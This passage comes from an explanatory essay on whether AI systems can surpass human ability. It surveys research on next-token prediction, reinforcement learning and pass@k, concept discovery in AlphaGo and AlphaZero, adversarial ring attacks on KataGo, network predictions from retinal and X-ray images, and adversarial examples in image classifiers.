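- **Selection** works even when most people are wrong, as long as those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. A model can then learn its law mainly from lawyers and its cryptography mainly from cryptographers.
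- **Generalization** combines facts that no single expert has. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both may be able to say where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could.

These experts were computer programs whose ignorance the researchers had designed, and real people share far more misconceptions. Still, the three mechanisms explain how imitation alone can produce a system that outdoes every individual it imitates. People already use all three when crowds vote, clients choose between specialists, and specialists pool what they know. So a weaker version of the second premise still holds, which is that a learner using only these mechanisms doesn't get beyond what its sources could have achieved together.

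### Predicting what people will write

Language models also train on a task that people rarely practise, which is guessing the next token of someone else's text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to try it. Each participant worked through a passage from a web page, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer. Over more than 18,000 guesses, people were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters also beat every participant. Seven people kept going for about five hours, and their accuracy stayed close to the average.

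Part of the gap arises because tokens often break words at places that seem odd to a person. The gap was much smaller when the researchers counted only whole words, though it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to the tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers used their answers to estimate how much probability people give to the correct token. People again did worse than small models. This estimate is less reliable because people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage score worse, and some participants found the scoring confusing.

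Pooling people's guesses doesn't seem to close the gap. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the combined guesses of 50 people correctly predicted 28 per cent of the words in a podcast transcript, against 36 per cent for GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. However, the people guessed separately rather than working as a team with time, reference books and statistical software.

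Predicting text is therefore a good candidate for an ability that no individual person has, although five hours of practice is far less than a model's training. The ability may also be shallow, since a model gains an advantage from knowing such things as how often thousands of rare surnames follow a given first name. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

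The result does expose an ambiguity in the second premise. The model learned to predict text written by people who were good at writing, so the data contained no human level of predicting skill for it to copy. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone who publishes a large number next to its two prime factors probably started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy. A program that had to predict the factors after seeing only the number would face a problem that people can't solve for very large numbers. Language models can't solve it either, so the example shows only that imitating human text can require more skill than people have.

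### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

The first premise, that competence comes from human data, is false for programs that learn a game entirely by self-play. It is plausible for language models, which all begin with human text. Whether it holds for them depends on whether later reinforcement learning creates abilities that the text did not supply or only helps a model choose among things it already learned from the text.

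Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k. They let a model attempt a problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will usually look incapable on a single attempt. It has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

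*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in this way. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition-level mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved on a single attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
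|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's reliability but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in programming and in problems with images. With many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

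A base model could reach a correct final number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind its rarest successes. Of the hardest AIME problems the model had solved, they could clearly judge six, and five of those had at least one sound solution. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself, but they checked this on only two problems.

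Yue and colleagues attribute this limit to the astronomically large number of possible texts. A chain of thought that departs far from what the base model would write is almost always nonsense and earns no reward, so training reinforces only solutions close to what the model already produces. A model can also acquire new patterns by learning from the worked solutions of a stronger model. When Yue and colleagues tested a model trained this way, it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

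Several papers from 2026 support this picture. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations of arithmetic errors and concludes that training changes which outputs the models favour without reshaping those representations.

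Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested the idea under tighter control. They invented an arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols and two kinds of problem. One gave a starting number and a list of operations, and the other gave the result and asked for the starting number. They taught some copies of a small model to reason only forwards from the start, others only backwards from the result, and the rest to use either strategy at random. All of them scored about 80 per cent on short problems. The researchers then trained the models on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The models taught one strategy never invented the other, and they levelled off at about 60 per cent for forwards reasoning and 50 per cent for backwards. The models taught both reached at least 95 per cent, mostly by learning which strategy suited which problem.

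Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept the figures but deny that these show an absence of new abilities. They point out that ordinary training is mostly on problems the model can already sometimes solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is virtually certain to succeed within 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. It only reduces the variety of the model's solutions, which makes other problems harder to solve. In one of their runs, the last three-quarters of training raised pass@1 from 37.3 to just 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

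Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. A refined version of this training raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On their other three tests, the gain was between zero and 0.4 points.

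It is also hard to prove that the base model could not have solved a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time, so some of the newly solved problems may have been improbable before rather than impossible. But the claim that the base model could already solve them is empty without a limit on the number of attempts, because a program that typed at random would eventually produce every proof.

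Another reply is that a little outside help can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In standard reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving the model about 20 worked solutions to problems near or beyond its limit before each of three rounds of training. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The range of solvable problems grew, but a teacher supplied the new patterns, as the first premise would predict. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range.

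The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a model trained only on next-token prediction. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. The paper suggests that a model can discover more through reinforcement learning if it has not yet seen the solutions.

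Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that required both, and they almost never solved problems that needed a different kind of strategy. Training directly on combinations works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, with the answer to one forming part of the next. After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69 per cent of chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models solved larger puzzles than those in training, using arrangements of operations that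 the training had not included. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings: practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

On present evidence, the first premise is mostly right about the individual steps and strategies models use, but doubtful about what models build from them. The steps and strategies come largely from human text, or from another model that learned from human text. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine them in longer and unfamiliar ways, at least when the training rewards it for doing so. Nearly all these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Nobody has published a comparable test of the much larger systems behind the mathematical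 results of 2026, so it is still unknown how far models can extend such combinations.

### Recombination and speed

The significance of all this depends on the fourth premise. Its claim about speed holds if the machine is compared with a human who has unlimited time. But speed explains fewer achievements than people assume. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right. A machine making a million complete attempts a second would need about three million years to find it by chance. A machine that does find such a proof must have been good at choosing where to look, which speed can't explain.

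The claim that recombination can never produce anything new is too broad. Every English book recombines 26 letters, and every proof in a given system recombines the same few axioms and rules. If the claim were true, people would have no originality either, so it would not distinguish them from machines.

The argument is much easier to defend if it claims only that a new combination is not enough to show a new form of intelligence. A new combination shows a new result, but showing a new ability would require evidence that people with the same pieces and a fair chance to assemble them could not have done so. The chess models don't meet that standard, because a group of the players they learned from could have voted on each move. The quasi-Riemann proof is a harder case, because mathematicians had never put its ideas together, but that doesn't show they couldn't have.

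Even under this narrower premise, a machine whose abilities were entirely human could still have a new method, because human data can determine what a model learns to produce without determining how it produces it. Zhang and colleagues' models learned every move from people, but they chose their own moves in a way no person does, by estimating, one character at a time, what a large population of players would write next.

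## Games learned without human examples

The chess models that outplayed their teachers could only pool what those players already knew. A program that learns entirely by self-play has no human teachers, so its skill has to come from the rules, its builders' design and its own practice. Go and chess are good games for studying such programs because people have played them for centuries and recorded millions of games.

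### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They compete for territory by surrounding it, and can capture enemy stones the same way. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a former world champion from South Korea. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players normally avoided shoulder hits that far from the edge, because the opponent can reply along the fourth line and secure a large strip of territory. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

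*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a player choosing one at random would have played the move roughly 30 times as often as that. If the estimate is accurate, human experience apparently steered players away from it.

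Move 37 stood out because experts knew this type of move and thought it was bad. A new sequence of moves would have been unremarkable at that stage, since *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that 99 per cent of professional games depart from every earlier recorded game by move 21. Move 37 surprised both Lee and the commentators, and Lee later said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses the move as its main example of knowledge that only a machine had.

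AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Move 37 was new, but it therefore does not show how much a program could find without human examples.

### What AlphaGo Zero found without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of Go and random play. Earlier that year, a stronger version of AlphaGo called Master had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) recounts. Human games were evidently unnecessary for reaching that level. Training on them may even have held Master back, although other differences in training could explain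 its loss.

Elo ratings give a rough idea of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and people. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) puts the highest rating any human has reached at no more than 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. By the usual formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. That figure is an extrapolation, because only other programs are strong enough opponents to measure AlphaGo Zero's rating.

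AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind reported that during training it found several of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later preferred variants that professionals did not use. It mastered ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them in their first lessons. Its play also went against some traditional advice. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner early because it strengthens the opponent's stones outside, but the program did so often, and professionals have since adopted the idea.

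AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, learned chess in the same way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong matches between familiar chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This counts against the idea that a machine without human teachers must think in a completely foreign way. Humans and AlphaZero probably share some concepts because those concepts are useful for playing chess well.

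The similarity may not extend through a whole network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to about 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. They describe the deeper layers as "alien", but a simpler explanation is that layers close to the output only have to select a move, so they may discard information about the position that earlier layers have already used.

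### Finding a new concept inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked, without knowing in advance what those concepts were. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on and use. When AlphaZero processes a chess position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that the network represents each concept as a direction, v, which is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

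The researchers found candidate directions by comparing plans. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations, and the search records how promising each one looks. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and others that it had examined and rated lower. They then solved this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

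- z⁺(t) is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation.
- z⁻(t) is the corresponding list for a continuation that AlphaZero rated lower.
- |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, so the concept uses as little of the network as possible.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 1, 1) in the other. The direction (0, 1, 0) separates them, because it gives 5 for the first and 1 for the second. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written without representing anything, so it has to be excluded. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. Finding the direction is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Standard software can find it even in a layer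 with 16,384 numbers.

Many of the resulting directions could be familiar ideas, or quirks of a single position. To make new ideas more likely, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

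The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. From each set they extracted a list of basic directions that could be combined to describe its positions. They then tried to rebuild each candidate concept from the human list and from AlphaZero's list:

novelty score = error using the human list − error using AlphaZero's list

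A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of basic directions the researchers tried. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both. The score compares only records of games, so a grandmaster could know an idea that left no clear trace in the sample.

### Teaching four world champions

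Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles illustrating three or four of them, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards |
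|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which justified a detour that seems to waste time. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas, although players usually sacrifice the queen for an immediate gain. The combination was new to the grandmaster, whose score on this concept rose from zero to two out of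 four.

The study shows that such teaching is possible, but it provides very little evidence of how well it works. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the numbers of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, the gain would be unlikely to be pure chance.

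Something other than chance or learning the concepts could also explain the gains. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong already do so. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so nobody can tell whether differences in their gains came from the players or the material.

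### Human Go after AlphaGo

The evidence that people can learn from such programs is much stronger in Go. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a publicly available program that learned mainly by self-play, to compare each move with the one KataGo would have made. For example, if KataGo estimated a 55 per cent chance of winning with its own move and 52 per cent with the human's, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

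By this measure, professional play barely improved between 1950 and 2016. It improved sharply once players had seen AlphaGo and could use similar programs. They also departed earlier from sequences found in previous games. Before 2016, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 points worse.

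The players seem to have learned something general rather than just memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved after move 20, when nearly every position is new and memory is of little use, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations. One weakness of the evidence is that the program used to judge the moves resembles those the players practise with, so players may have learned to choose moves it rates highly even where its ratings are wrong.

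Another comparison makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed expert play, describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

### Errors that amateurs would not make

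KataGo can beat any human professional, but it has a weakness that a human player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond, and training rewarded it for beating that copy.

The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo through a technicality in the scoring rules. After they closed that loophole, a new adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring and loses all of it at once. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million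 positions before each move.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Fixing the problem proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the ring attack to its training since December 2022. The program became good at resisting the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated error, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing.
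- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. A new adversary then beat the result in 81 per cent of games at a lower but still superhuman setting, using less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defended program's training.
- They built a program around a different type of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

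With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake, because its opponent misjudges them in the same way. Some of their defended programs had trained on many rings and still failed when the stones inside were arranged slightly differently. The variants look almost the same to a person, and an amateur can easily learn to defend against all of them.

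### New knowledge or a new form of intelligence

People who see only new knowledge in these games can point to how easily humans absorbed it. The champions studied a dozen or so solved puzzles, and professionals improved within a few years of AlphaGo's victory. If people can use an idea after seeing some examples, it must fit the way they already think. On this view, the programs found good moves that people had overlooked, and finding them didn't require a new form of intelligence.

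The opposing argument is that learning an idea is much easier than finding it. Professional Go players had centuries of records, strong incentives and thousands of capable colleagues, yet by KataGo's measure they barely improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo. Finding these ideas may therefore have required an ability that people lacked even when working together. The champions' success also doesn't show whether they could have learned the concepts they never saw, since the researchers had selected those that could be taught. Even after the lesson, the champions disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles.

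But people also learn concepts from each other that they could not have found themselves. Most students who learn calculus could never have invented it, and nobody concludes that Newton had a different form of intelligence. If people can learn a concept that a system found, the concept isn't beyond human understanding, but the system may still have an ability or a method that people lack.

Playing strength is better evidence of a new ability. After years of learning from the programs, people still lose to them. The programs could be winning through speed, as Deep Blue largely did by examining around 200 million positions a second. But Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by modern KataGo at 64 positions per move, which a professional could look at in a few minutes. Most of KataGo's advantage must therefore come from how well it judges a position and chooses what to examine.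 No individual has matched this ability, and probably no team of players working without such programs could. A person with unlimited time and memory could, because Go is a finite game and they could eventually work out the best move in every position.

KataGo gained its judgment from far more practice than anyone could fit into a lifetime, so, as with Ayumu the chimpanzee, we don't know whether people would catch up with equal practice. But the amount of practice doesn't easily explain the ring attack, because KataGo has practiced vastly more than the amateurs who see the danger. KataGo usually judges whether stones are safe better than a professional does, yet it fails on a shape that is easy for people. This suggests that its method differs from the human one, though it doesn't show what that method is.

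## Patterns in data that people do not perceive

A Go player can see every stone that KataGo responds to, even if the player judges the position less well. In medicine and biology, however, networks have found information that experts did not know was in the data. If people still can't find it after a fair chance to learn, the networks have a new ability. It is also harder to argue that the networks copied a human skill, because in most of these cases no human was known to have it.

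### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check it for disease. They did not think the photograph also showed whether the patient was male or female. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks learned from recorded facts about each patient, such as sex, age or blood pressure, rather than from a doctor's reading of the image. The researchers then tested the networks on 13,025 other patients.

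For sex, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a system separates two groups. If someone picks one man and one woman at random, these networks give the man the higher "male" score 97 per cent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The networks did less well on other traits, as the results for the larger of the two test groups show:

| Trait | Networks' average error | Average error if one always guesses the mean |
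|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The researchers also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.72 for a standard risk calculator and 0.66 for the patient's age alone. The photograph may therefore add little to what a doctor can infer from age, but the test included only 150 such events, so all three figures are uncertain.

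Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later reported a network that came close, with an AUC of 0.93. The network's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from a different eye clinic, and to 69.4 per cent in eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The signal is real, but some of the network's skill depended on the kind of photographs it had trained on.

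Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for the cues that let a network tell men's retinas from women's. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to come up with 14 guesses about how the retinas differ. Five of the guesses held up in two further sets of photographs. For example, the men's retinas had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

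The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they had improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large gain. People had evidently failed at the task because nobody had shown them what to look for, much as the students had lost to Ayumu because they lacked practice.

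People may still be unable to match the best networks. The cues came from a network that had trained on 3,306 photographs and reached an AUC of only 0.73, whereas Poplin and colleagues used nearly 1.8 million photographs. Their networks may rely on many fainter cues that nobody has identified. Saliency maps give only limited help in finding them. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks on the eyes of diabetic patients and found that the maps highlighted different regions in men and women. They warn that a map shows where the evidence is but doesn't identify it.

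### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do so using patients' self-reported race. They stress that this is a social category, not a biological one. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even when trained on one hospital's images and tested on another's. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

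The researchers tested several simple explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, but when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, which include bone, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

They also degraded the images. Networks trained on 160-by-160-pixel images still had AUCs above 0.95, and even 4-by-4-pixel images gave results slightly better than chance. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these images were X-rays, although networks trained on them still performed well. A single patch covering a ninth of the image gave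 AUCs between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on its position. But blurring the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

Sixteen pixels can show little more than the rough distribution of light and dark, so part of the signal must be crude. One possibility is shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but is unrelated to the intended task. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks meant to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Recognising the hospital helps if one hospital has more sick patients than another, but it fails everywhere else.

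A hospital shortcut can't easily explain the results for race, because they held up across hospitals and when Gichoya and colleagues used images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. Subtler shortcuts remain possible, though no single cue accounts for the networks' accuracy on X-rays. In 2024 William Lotter reported that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence networks' predictions of race. Differences in health and medical care may also contribute. *Bias in vital signs?* found that a program could partly predict ethnicity from measurements such as blood pressure, with an AUC of 0.64, even when it used only invasive measurements, which skin colour is less likely to distort.

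If the cue is a machine setting, the network has still detected something that radiologists overlooked, but it has learned nothing about bodies. Anyone with a record of the settings could then make the same prediction with simple statistics.

The evidence about people is also weaker here than for the retina. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, radiologists do no better than chance on this task. But radiologists don't routinely learn their patients' race or use it in diagnosis, so they get no practice. A fair comparison would train them on thousands of X-rays labeled by race, as the networks were, and then test them on new ones.

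### Features that look like noise

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that had recognised an elephant may now confidently label it a clock. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such errors often come from patterns that do predict the right answer but mean nothing to people. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the networks.

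In their terms, a feature is any number f(x) that a network can compute from a picture x, adjusted to average zero. Suppose the network has to separate dogs from cats, and let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat.

- The feature is **useful** if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats.
- It is **robust** if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change, δ, to every picture, so that the feature becomes f(x + δ).

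The shape of an ear is likely to be a robust clue, because a faint change to the pixels won't alter it much. A faint texture, by contrast, might average +0.1 in dogs and −0.1 in cats. A network can combine many such clues into a reliable answer, but an attacker who can shift each by 0.5 can reverse what they indicate. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any clue that helps, robust or not.

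To test whether such non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network to classify pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. For a dog, it might be "cat".
3. They changed the picture slightly so that the network classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
4. They labelled the changed picture "cat".
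5. They trained a new network from scratch on the changed pictures and their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

A person who studied the new training set would conclude that the labels were wrong. In one version, the researchers chose the target classes at random. In a stricter version, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". They used pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

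| What the network trained on | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures (%) | Correct on ordinary ImageNet pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned from the faint changes, which means those changes contained information about what cats look like in ordinary photographs.

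Other researchers disputed parts of this account. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that a little visible information could leak through in the random version, though Ilyas and colleagues replied that the fixed version guards against this. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples contain useful features and others do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes those without useful features as blind spots of a particular trained network.

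Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made training sets with only robust or only non-robust features, then compared networks trained on these sets with networks trained on full pictures. When the networks learned from labels, as in the original experiment, the non-robust features gave 65 per cent of the accuracy that full pictures gave. This fell to 14 per cent when the networks learned by removing noise from pictures, and to 7 per cent when they learned to match altered copies of the same picture. The robust features gave between 78 and 88 per cent in all three cases. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. However, they extracted the features from networks trained on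 labels, which may have biased the comparison.

Another account attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so their patterns overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this is at least one cause, and notes that no explanation is widely accepted. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that networks trained to resist attacks drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

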